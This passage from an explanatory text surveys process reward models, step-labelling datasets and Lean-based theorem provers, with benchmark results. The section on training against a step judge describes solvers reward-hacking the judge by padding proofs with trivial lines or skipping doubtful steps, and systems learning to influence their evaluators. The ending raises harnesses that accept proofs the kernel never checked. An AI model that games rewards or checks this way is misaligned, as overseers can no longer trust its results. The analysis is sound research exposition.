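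Suppose a solver writes "let's try induction" on a problem where induction can't work. Nothing in the step is false. VersaPRM's rubric would allow a good label, and Lightman's annotators might choose neutral. Uesato's annotators might call it a major mistake, because the solver has to abandon the plan. Judges trained on these labels would learn slightly different standards.

Steps after the first mistake are even harder to judge. If a solution has $x=2$ where the right value is 3, and then doubles it to get 4, the doubling is valid but the 4 is wrong. Lightman and colleagues therefore stopped labelling at the first incorrect step, and Uesato and colleagues counted everything after it as incorrect.

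### From step scores to a choice

A trained PRM gives step $t$ a number $p_t$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the chance that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, the system has to combine these numbers. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them,

$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K,$$

and treated the result as the chance that all $K$ steps are correct. Another common rule takes the lowest score in the solution.

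Multiplying the step scores and taking the lowest one can rank solutions differently. A solution with ten steps scored 0.95 each has a product of 0.60 and a lowest score of 0.95. A solution with three steps scored 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70 has a product of 0.69 and a lowest score of 0.70. Multiplying favours the short solution, because small doubts about many steps lower the product, while taking the lowest score favours the long one.

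For best-of-N selection, the system ranks solutions by the combined score. For training, the step scores can serve as rewards, or the judge can pick the best of several candidate next steps for the solver to learn to imitate.

### The first comparison

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tried both uses on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model. Their annotators produced 9,856 step labels across 1,560 solutions. For comparison, the team trained another judge on final answers alone, as Cobbe and colleagues had done. They measured how often each system's final answer was wrong, and how often people found a faulty step in solutions whose final answer was right.

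| Training of the solver | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Answer-trained judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Answer-trained judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step-trained judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |
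| Imitation, then the answer-trained judge's choices | Answer-trained judge | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then the step-trained judge's choices | Step-trained judge | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The team used STaR's method to reward right answers. The resulting model got nearly as many answers right as one trained to imitate worked solutions, but more of its right answers came with faulty steps. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model trained on answers wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then gave the correct answer, 12.

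The judges trained on steps and on answers performed about equally well. The measurements couldn't have distinguished them, since the 3.5% rate would fall to 0.5% if both raters had to see a fault and rise to 6.5% if only one did. Surprisingly, the answer-trained judge agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it had learned from only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the judge found it easier to recognise a bad step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold elsewhere, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer in problems like these.

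### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their solver and judges all started from a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human feedback, and worked on problems from the MATH benchmark. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The team mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current judge, because labelling obvious blunders does little to improve a judge. Each of these solutions contained at least one step the judge had rated wrongly. As labels came in, the team retrained the judge and looked for new wrong solutions that it scored highly. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

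The solver wrote 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. The step-trained judge's top choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an answer-trained judge and 69.6% for a majority vote. Its lead grew with the number of solutions. The step-trained judge also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained judge and 61.3% for voting.

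The two judges had learned from different solutions, so the gap might have come from the data. The team therefore trained smaller judges on the same set of solutions with different kinds of labels. Labels from the large step judge on each step worked best, followed by its single verdict on each whole solution, and then a check against the answer key. The large judge's verdicts already accounted for right answers reached through bad reasoning, so the remaining advantage of step labels presumably came from showing where the mistake was.

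OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described a model trained "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". That is misleading, because the team never trained the solver on those rewards. The experiment showed that step labels produce a better judge for selecting solutions. It did not show that the selected solutions were sounder, since the scores counted only final answers.

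### Labels without annotators

Few teams could afford 800,000 human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with a program that works as follows:

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step to be labelled.
2. Have a language model finish the solution $N$ times from that point.
3. Count how many of the $N$ final answers match the key.

If $m$ of them match, the "soft" label is $m/N$. The "hard" label is 1 if any match and 0 otherwise. The team used hard labels with $N=8$ and scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step.

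Suppose the step is "cross out the sixes in 16/64, which leaves 1/4". The model only has to report the answer, so all eight continuations end in 1/4 and the step gets a label of 1 under either rule. A valid step such as "divide the top and bottom by 2 to get 8/32" leaves more work. If the model reaches the wrong answer in two of its eight continuations, the soft label is 0.75, lower than for the invalid step.

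The label therefore measures the chance of reaching the right answer from a step, which can be low for a valid step and high for an invalid one. If the model finishes a hard problem correctly only 5% of the time after a valid step, all eight continuations fail 66% of the time, and the step gets a hard label of "bad". If the model recovers from a mistake 10% of the time, the mistaken step gets a hard label of "good" 57% of the time.

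Using more continuations doesn't fix this. With four, the mistaken step would pass only 34% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that the hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. They attributed the decline to false accepts.

Still, measuring a step's promise is useful if the goal is right answers. With 256 solutions per problem from each of three large solvers, the Math-Shepherd judge beat an answer-trained judge on MATH-500 by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points. Training on its step scores raised the MATH score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 28.6% to 33.0%. Training with rewards from an answer-trained judge raised it to 31.3%.

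### Can these judges find mistakes?

These selection and training results on MATH are all based on counting right answers. Zheng and colleagues tested step judges directly. They had experts with doctoral-level training mark the first mistake in solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level collections OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. At least three experts had to agree on each solution. The experts could consult reference solutions, but they still disagreed so often that the team discarded about 30% of the solutions, probably including some of the hardest. The finished benchmark has 3,400 cases.

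The annotations also show how often solutions with the right answer contained a faulty step: 3.5% of the time on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solvers were open models from 2024 or earlier, so today's rates may be lower. Still, the trend is a problem for labels based on promise, because on hard problems a continuation that reaches the right answer is weak evidence that the steps before it were sound.

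ProcessBench scores a judge by its F1, the harmonic mean of how often it finds the first mistake in a faulty solution and how often it passes a correct one, so a judge that passes everything gets zero. The Math-Shepherd judge averaged 31.5. A judge that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5, though that dataset's labels covered only MATH problems. General language models could also judge solutions when asked to find the mistake. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9.

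Some of the same researchers, at Alibaba's Qwen team, then tried to build a better judge. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same base model on labels from different sources. They had each judge pick the best of eight solutions on seven benchmarks, then tested it on ProcessBench.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
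|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's verdicts, same data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| Sampled continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |

The human labels were best for finding mistakes but not for picking answers. The differences in picking answers are small, and a plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four judges. The two tasks may still conflict somewhat. A judge should reject a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step, but doing so can lose it a point on a test that checks only answers.

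Zhang and colleagues found signs that developers who relied on this test had drifted back towards judging answers. Four publicly available step judges gave their lowest score in a solution to the final step, which usually contains the answer, more than 40% of the time.

The kind of label also affects how to combine the scores. If every step of a five-step solution has a promise of 0.8, the chance of a right answer is about 0.8. Multiplying the scores gives 0.33 because it counts the same uncertainty five times. Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last step's score when judges were trained on sampled continuations, but multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better when judges were trained on verdicts from people or a language model.

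To fix this, they kept a training solution only if the sampled continuations and a language model agreed on where its first mistake was, which discarded about 60% of the data. Filtering a larger collection this way produced judges that averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench with seven billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. Of 521 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, the larger judge located the fault in about 66%, compared with 14% for the original Math-Shepherd judge.

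On this evidence, the value of judging steps depends on the goal. The larger Qwen judge scored 69.3% at picking the best of eight solutions, and an answer-trained judge of the same size scored 68.9%, a difference that hardly justifies the extra effort. But the Qwen judge scored 78.3 at finding mistakes, while the answer-trained judge scored 38.9.

Later work hasn't removed the need for good step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) presents a training method that beat the Qwen judge by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench. But the Qwen judge, which had far more step labels, was still the strongest overall, and a judge trained on cheap substitute labels did very badly.

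### Long proofs

Even a good step judge has trouble with length. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, each independently of the others, and rejects a proof if it flags any step. A correct proof with 50 steps passes with probability

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

so the judge rejects 64% of correct proofs of that length. A ten-step proof would pass 82% of the time.

The larger Qwen judge passed 97.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench, which average 5.1 steps, and 78.8% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, which average 7.4 steps. If its errors were independent from step to step, it would wrongly flag about 0.4% of sound steps on GSM8K and 3.2% on Omni-MATH. At the higher rate, only about a fifth of correct 50-step proofs would pass. The judge trained on Zhang and colleagues' sampled continuations was much worse, rejecting 59% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, which average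 fewer than nine steps.

Independence is a simplifying assumption, similar to the constant error rate at each step that *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses to model where a solution first goes wrong. A judge's errors probably cluster. If it misjudges a technique, it may flag every use of it in one proof and nothing in the next. It would then reject fewer correct proofs than the formula predicts for the same share of wrongly flagged steps. But repeating the check would help less, because the judge would tend to make the same mistakes.

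A developer can also lower the threshold for passing a step, but the judge will then miss more real errors. Ranking solutions by the product of their step scores avoids a fixed threshold but still penalises longer solutions. If a judge gives each step of a 50-step proof a 98% chance of being right, the proof scores 0.36, while a three-step proof can score nearly 0.5 even if the judge gives one of its steps only a 50% chance.

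### Training against a step judge

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models when training DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics because of reward hacking, and step judges are vulnerable to it too. *VeriGate* (2026) says step judges make training more efficient, but warns that a solver can exploit systematic flaws in their scores without reasoning any better. Human step labels reduce these flaws but can't eliminate them, because the judge still has to generalise to unlabelled text.

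If the solver's reward is the sum of its step scores, it could exploit this by padding its solution with true but useless lines such as "1/4 = 1/4", each of which deserves a high score for correctness. Rewarding only the lowest step score removes that incentive, but the solver might then gain by skipping any step that looks doubtful, including one the argument needs.

A judge can also fall behind the solver it trains. Before Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, picking solutions with the Math-Shepherd judge gave 37.3% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After training, voting did better, with 42.3% compared with 41.1% for the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger solver.

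Some AI safety researchers also favour step rewards because a system rewarded for outcomes might learn to influence its evaluators, for example by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people reward each action on its own merits, the system gains nothing from that action's later effects on them. OpenAI added that step rewards train a model to reason in ways people endorse, and that in mathematics this had improved performance.

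The argument depends on where the step labels come from. Math-Shepherd's labels come from final answers, so a judge trained on them rewards steps for leading to the right answer. Training a solver on that judge's scores therefore doesn't discourage it from crossing out the sixes.

### Can answers replace step labels?

In principle, a system might not need step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps.

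Shop receipts that show only the total give an idea of how this works. One receipt won't reveal the price of bread, but enough receipts for different baskets will. Jia and colleagues assume that each step has a hidden reward and that the outcome $R$ is the sum of these rewards. Their method looks for the step rewards $r$ that best reproduce the observed totals by minimising

$$\sum_{(\tau,R)}\Bigl(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Bigr)^2,$$

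where $\tau$ is a solution with $H$ steps, $a_h$ is step $h$ and $s_h$ is the situation before it. A trainer can then use the estimated rewards as though someone had labelled the steps.

With $n$ solutions to learn from, the error in the estimated average reward of any new solver is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

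Here $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration, which must include the true one. $C$ is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, between the new solver's probability of reaching that situation and taking that step and the same probability for the solver that supplied the data. Earlier analyses needed a similar ratio for whole solutions, and that ratio can be exponentially larger.

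The result is weaker for mathematical proofs than it first appears. If solutions become ten times longer, $n$ has to grow a thousandfold to keep the bound the same, even if $C$ doesn't change. A language model's situation is also normally everything it has written so far. By the last step that includes the whole solution, so comparing steps is no easier than comparing solutions. The usual guarantees for step rewards depend on $C$ too, so the comparison still holds, but both guarantees may be of little use for long proofs.

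The assumption that an outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards matters more. If step rewards measure validity, a solution that crosses out the sixes should have a lower total than one that divides by 16, but both score 1 against an answer key. Varied problems would expose the crossing out, but not Minerva's false step with the sines, which always leads to the right answer. The theorem shows that outcome rewards can replace step rewards when they reflect everything the trainer cares about.

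Jia and colleagues also consider rewarding steps for their promise, as Math-Shepherd does. They prove that this can lead to a worse solver, while rewarding the change in promise, called the advantage, can't. If a solution has an 80% chance of success, a line of padding leaves it at 80%. Rewarding promise would give that line 0.8, while rewarding the change would give it nothing. But crossing out the sixes might raise the chance from 90% to 100%, so it would still earn 0.1 for the change.

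### Checking steps by rule

A fixed rule can check steps without a learned judge. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), steps use declared operations, each with a type signature that specifies what kind of thing the operation takes and returns. The system turns the signature into an automatic check, called a contract, so there are no steps to label and no learned judge to fool. The paper argues that PRMs bring back the weakness that RLVR removed by replacing learned reward models with automatic checks. It also cites Kamoi and colleagues (2026), who keep a learned judge but train it with formal verification tools instead of human labels.

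A rule still accepts errors it doesn't test for. Suppose a type check requires only that simplifying a fraction returns a fraction. It would accept crossing out the threes in 13/34 to get 1/4. A stricter rule could also require the two fractions to be equal. That would reject 13/34 = 1/4, but it would still accept crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, because those fractions are equal.

To stop the crossing out itself, the designer has to control which operations the solver can use. If the solver can divide the top and bottom of a fraction by a common factor but has no operation for crossing out digits, it can't make the pupil's mistake. But somebody then has to write an operation for every legitimate move in mathematics, much as Bobrow had to write a pattern for every turn of phrase.

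## How do systems learn from a formal proof checker?

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs. It has a few basic rules of inference, and every proof has to reduce to them, so it doesn't need a separate operation for every valid step. Users can add new methods of proof, and the program still checks the results against the same rules.

Robin Milner and his collaborators developed this idea in the early 1970s in a system called LCF. LCF treated a theorem as a kind of data that only the basic rules could create. Users could write programs, called tactics, that searched for proofs by any method. A faulty tactic might fail to find a proof, but it couldn't produce a false theorem.

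Lean first appeared in 2013, when its main designer, Leonardo de Moura, worked at Microsoft Research. Its tactics build a complete record of the argument, called a proof term, which the kernel then checks. For example, the proof term showing that "P and Q" implies "Q and P" is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order.

Almost everyone who uses Lean builds on Mathlib instead of starting from the axioms. Volunteers have been developing this library since 2017, and by May 2025 it had over 210,000 theorems and 100,000 definitions that new proofs can use.

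### A short proof

This Lean proof shows that the square of an even number is even:

```lean
theorem even_square (n k : ℕ) (h : n = 2 * k) : n * n = 2 * (2 * k * k) := by
  rw [h]
  ring
```

The first line is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers, $n$ and $k$, and an assumption, `h`, that $n$ is twice $k$. The goal, after the last standalone colon, is to prove that $n \times n$ is twice another whole number, $2k^2$. In Lean, `by` means that tactics follow.

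The second line uses `h` to replace each $n$ in the goal with $2k$, giving $2k \times 2k = 2 \times (2k \times k)$. The third line proves this with `ring`, a Mathlib tactic that proves identities by ordinary algebra. No goals remain, and the kernel checks the finished proof term.

An author who can't finish the proof can write `sorry` instead of `ring`. Lean will then process the file with a warning, but the theorem doesn't count as proved. This placeholder lets people check the outline of a long proof before they fill in the details. Benchmarks also set problems by giving a statement followed by `sorry`, which the system must replace with a proof.

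A pupil who wanted to simplify 16/64 in Lean by crossing out the sixes would first have to prove that matching digits can be cancelled this way. That rule is false, since it would turn 13/34 into 1/4, so Lean's kernel would reject any attempted proof.

### The learning loop

A model can learn from Lean without an answer key. It proposes a proof, Lean checks it, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the proof is complete and 0 if it isn't. Training makes the successful proofs more probable, and the improved model tries again. STaR used much the same loop, but it kept every solution with the right final answer, even if the reasoning was flawed, whereas Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows.

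Some systems write a whole proof before submitting it. Others submit one tactic at a time, and Lean returns either an error or the remaining goals. This gives them an exact check of every step without annotators, but only for validity. A valid tactic can fail to advance the proof, or even replace a true goal with a false one, so the system still has to learn which steps are promising.

GPT-f, which Polu and Sutskever built at OpenAI in 2020, was an early language model that wrote proofs one step at a time. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, credit it with showing that a model trained on mathematical text could write useful proof steps after fine-tuning on formal proofs. At that stage, the model was mostly imitating existing proofs.

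In 2022, Polu and colleagues applied expert iteration. The system searches for proofs of many statements, adds those the checker accepts to its training data, and trains on them before searching again. A search can find a proof that the model would rarely write in one attempt. Training then makes such proofs more likely, so the next search can find harder ones.

Progress was slow at first. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 36.6% for the 2022 system on miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems in formal languages. The best score it lists from before the summer of 2024 is 43.4%.

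### AlphaProof's training problems

Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof, a Lean prover from Google DeepMind modelled on AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Every game of Go starts from the same empty board, so AlphaZero could always practise by playing another game. A prover needs different theorems to practise on, and people had written far fewer problems in Lean than in ordinary language.

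The team therefore turned to autoformalisation. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand, and a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was trained on these and later examples to do the same. When a problem already had a trusted translation, AlphaProof used a small amount of computation to try to prove that a new translation was equivalent to it. Each translation that AlphaProof proved equivalent became another training example. The translator eventually turned about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

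Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator's first attempt was right 60% of the time, and only a third of the time in combinatorics. Such errors would make a benchmark unreliable, but they did little harm to the training, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement and could still practise on a mistranslated one. If the translator left out a necessary assumption, for instance, AlphaProof could learn from proving the statement false.

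A component called the matchmaker chose which problems AlphaProof attempted. It gave higher priority to new problems and those AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and lower priority to those it always or never solved. Problems with recent failures got more computation, up to a limit. This selection is close to the "edge of competence" at which Zhang and colleagues found that RLVR helped most.

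### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof's neural network has three billion parameters. It first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then imitated 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib. Given the current goals in Lean, it suggests tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need.

AlphaProof's reward depends on a proof's length as well as its correctness. The system loses one point for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, only the longest branch counts. Suppose the first tactic leaves two subgoals that need three and seven more tactics. The proof uses 11 tactics in all, but it scores −8, for the split and the longer branch. If the subgoals needed five tactics each, the total would still be 11 but the score would be −6. This encourages the system to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

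Starting from the original statement, the search builds a tree of possible proofs. At each set of goals $s$, it follows the tactic $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

The first term, $Q$, is higher when the proof seems closer to completion. It equals $\gamma^{T-1}$, where $T$ is the estimated number of tactics the goal needs and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, $Q$ would be 1 for a goal that needs one tactic and 0.66 for a goal that needs five. In the second term, $\pi$ is the probability the network assigns to the tactic, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. This term favours tactics to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. The numbers $c(s)$ and $\tau$ control the term's weight.

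When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, every subgoal must be proved. The search starts with the one that looks hardest, because proving the easier ones is of little use if that one can't be proved.

Training used the proofs and disproofs that the search found, along with some of the original Mathlib steps, but not the failed attempts. The main phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days.

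### Training on one problem

When AlphaProof still cannot solve a problem, it trains again on variants of that problem, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes simpler versions, generalisations, possible lemmas and similar problems, and a program makes more variants by systematically changing the assumptions and goals. Promising variants are used to generate others, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on them along with the original problem. By solving an easy variant, it can learn a technique for a slightly harder one, and so on up to the original problem.

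Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on three sets of problems kept out of training. The IMO set has 258 past non-geometry problems. The last column covers 189 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formalised problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition.

| Computation per problem | miniF2F | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
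| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computation in the last row as in the first, but still left over 40% of the harder problems unsolved. With the largest budget, it solved 75.7% of the IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

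### The 2024 olympiad

The team froze the system before the 2024 IMO and tried it on that year's problems. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Four of these asked for an answer, such as all the functions with some property, as well as a proof. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each of the four, and AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. This removed 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

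AlphaProof proved problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of training on variants of the problem. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all three proofs full marks. Only five human contestants solved problem 6. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The two systems together scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

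Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours and no experts to restate the problems in Lean. Hubert and colleagues compare the experts' help to translating the exam paper into a contestant's own language. This comparison seems to understate the help a little, since the experts' first attempts to formalise problem 5 failed, and they still hadn't succeeded by the end of the first day. The extra time was clearly essential to the system's successes, but the human translations may not have been, because the automatic translator correctly formalised all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

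### Breaking a theorem into subgoals

A long proof can be almost complete and still earn nothing. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which Ren, Shao and colleagues released in 2025, reduces this problem by turning one theorem into several smaller ones:

1. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, plans the proof in ordinary language and writes the main steps as Lean statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
2. A smaller prover tries to replace each `sorry`.
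3. If it succeeds everywhere, a program joins the pieces into a complete proof and pairs it with the written plan as a training example.
4. The final model learns from these examples, then trains by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise.

To show that $n^2+n$ is always even, a plan might say that $n^2+n=n(n+1)$, that either $n$ or $n+1$ is even, and that a product with an even factor is even. Lean can check this outline before anyone has proved the three claims, with `sorry` standing in for each missing proof. If those proofs are the only gaps, the claims together imply the theorem. The check doesn't establish that the claims are true, or that they are easier to prove than the theorem.

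Dividing a proof into parts can greatly increase a system's chance of finding it. Suppose a proof has six parts, and a model proves each part 30% of the time. An attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in 1,400 tries, so 48 attempts give only a 3.4% chance of a proof. If the system instead makes eight attempts at each part, also 48 in total, it proves all six parts about 70% of the time. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the system has already found a good division.

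DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 88.9% on miniF2F, but Hubert and colleagues reported a score of 5.3% on their set of Putnam problems. Breaking a proof into subgoals probably helps less when the hard part is finding the right subgoals.

Vamshi and Yang left the small provers they tested unchanged and had a model suggest subgoals in ordinary language during the search. Lean can't check such subgoals directly, so another model scored them, and the search combined these scores with the share of proof attempts that Lean accepted. With 32 attempts per problem, an eight-billion-parameter prover solved 26 of PutnamBench's 659 problems, up from 18 without this method. With 128 attempts, it solved 36, up from 22, but still failed on about 95% of the problems.

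### Where provers stand in 2026

The most widely reported test of formal provers is PutnamBench. *PutnamBench* (2024) introduced it with 640 theorems, formalised by hand in up to three proof languages. The current version has 672 problems. According to Trishul Lab's *PutnamBench* page, the methods first tried on it together proved less than 1% of the theorems.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) collects many of the later scores. The table adds the results above and a claim by the company Logical Intelligence about its own prover, Aleph. The dates are publication dates.

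| System | Date | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| All methods tried at launch | 2024 | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 5.3%* |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 50.4% |
| AlphaProof | November 2025 | 56.1%* |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 87.9% |
| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | 88.8% |
| Aleph | August 2026 | 100% |
| EasyProver | October 2026 | 99.6% |

*On the 189 problems that Hubert and colleagues used.

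The systems had different amounts of time and computation, so small differences in their results mean little. PutnamBench is no longer useful for ranking the best provers. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page reports an average of about six hours and $74 per problem, and a maximum of $1,469.

The EasyProver result may matter more than Aleph's perfect score because Ganguly and colleagues used Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5 without training it as a prover. Lean supervises the search for a proof instead of the training. The model runs as an agent that can test tactics in Lean, look up theorems and give parts of a proof to copies of itself. Each copy works separately and returns only its result, such as a finished lemma or a counterexample, so the main agent doesn't have to read every failed attempt. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

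General models had been much weaker a year earlier. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* reports that the best of several AI agent set-ups found 213 PutnamBench proofs, enough for third place on the leaderboard around December 2025. Specialised provers kept a clear lead on harder material. Logical Intelligence reports that, as of May 2026, Aleph had proved 14 of 41 theorems from recent research papers, compared with 7 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Claude Opus 4.7. The company says the test's creators confirmed its result.

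It isn't clear how much of EasyProver's success comes from the model and how much from the system around it, because Ganguly and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 with Lean alone. Although the model received "no additional training", Anthropic may have included Lean proofs in its original training.

Fable 5 may also have seen solutions to some of the problems in ordinary language. This can't make an accepted proof wrong, but it weakens the evidence that the system can prove new results. Newer competitions are a better test. EasyProver proved formal versions of all six problems from the 2026 IMO, though Ganguly and colleagues can't rule out contamination there either. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports a stricter test, in which the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 Putnam problems by the end of the competition and the other 4 in the following days.

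Benchmark designers have responded with private or harder problems. According to Epoch AI, ProofBench keeps its 100 leaderboard problems private and gives no partial credit. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses difficult theorems, most of which people have already proved in ordinary language. Its organiser usually drops any problem that Harmonic's Aristotle can solve from a single request.

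AI systems are making rapid progress even on these harder theorems. At the start of June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led lean-eval with 45 problems solved. In late November, Axiom Prover led with 264, although the benchmark may have gained problems in between. The theorems it had proved included the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions, which mathematicians settled only in 2025, and the existence of Milnor's exotic seven-dimensional sphere.

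A system that scores high in competition mathematics can do worse on other formal proofs. Ganguly and colleagues also gave EasyProver 2,000 statements about computer programs, which involve details such as the largest number a variable can hold. It proved 52.7% of them with a limit of 30 minutes each. The rate was 84.1% for claims about edge cases but 31.0% for explicit contracts, which specify what a program must do. Some of the unproved statements may be false, since a language model wrote them.

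### What the checker adds

A formal checker such as Lean never accepts an incorrect proof, provided its kernel is sound. An imperfect verifier limits how much extra sampling can help, but with Lean the system can keep sampling until a proof passes, and that proof will be correct.

This is why formal provers can make good use of extra computation. AlphaProof could try hundreds of thousands of variants without a person reading any of the proofs, and EasyProver could run hundreds of agents on a lemma and accept any proof that passed the checker.

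A system that trains on proofs accepted by Lean is training on correct mathematics, provided the software around Lean's kernel has no loopholes. However, each proof establishes only the statement as written in Lean, which may be a mistranslation of the intended one.

### What the checker costs

A proof with a good idea but a gap in it earns no reward from Lean. Human judges at the IMO can award part of the seven points for a problem, but AlphaProof's team could submit only complete proofs, and the team's 28 points came from four full scores. In training, a model that fails every attempt at a theorem learns nothing from those attempts, as also happens under GRPO. Variants, subgoals and the option of disproving a statement help because they give the model tasks it can complete.

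The checker also depends on its library. When Hubert and colleagues built AlphaProof, Mathlib lacked so much of olympiad geometry, including incircles and congruence, that stating many geometry problems was impractical. Even outside geometry, they had to add some definitions, tactics and about 100 elementary theorems. Research mathematics is a harder case, because mathematicians often introduce new concepts as they go. Success on lean-eval is weak evidence that systems can cope with this, since its problems need at most a page or so of definitions beyond Mathlib.

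Someone also has to translate the mathematics into Lean. The Lean version of a proof can be much longer than the original because it must include the routine details that the original leaves to the reader. AxiomProver's solution to the first 2025 Putnam problem was 652 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, in about 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate project to formalise the theorem, compiled the code and confirmed the result.

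AI can now do much of this work, but a reward for passing the check doesn't encourage a model to write proofs that other people can use. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic favours short proofs, which aren't always clear. lean-eval accepts any correct proof, however unreadable. Buzzard said the code for Fermat's Last Theorem couldn't go into Mathlib.

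## Does a machine-checked proof prove what was claimed?

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the theorem may be false or the paper announcing it may be wrong. This can happen in three ways. The software around Lean's kernel may report success for a proof that the kernel never checked. The statement in Lean may differ from the theorem its author had in mind. And the formal proof may follow a different argument from the written one, so the written argument could still be wrong.

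### Proofs the kernel never checked

Software for training or testing a prover typically runs each proof through Lean and looks for error messages and signs of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. If it finds none, it counts the proof as correct.

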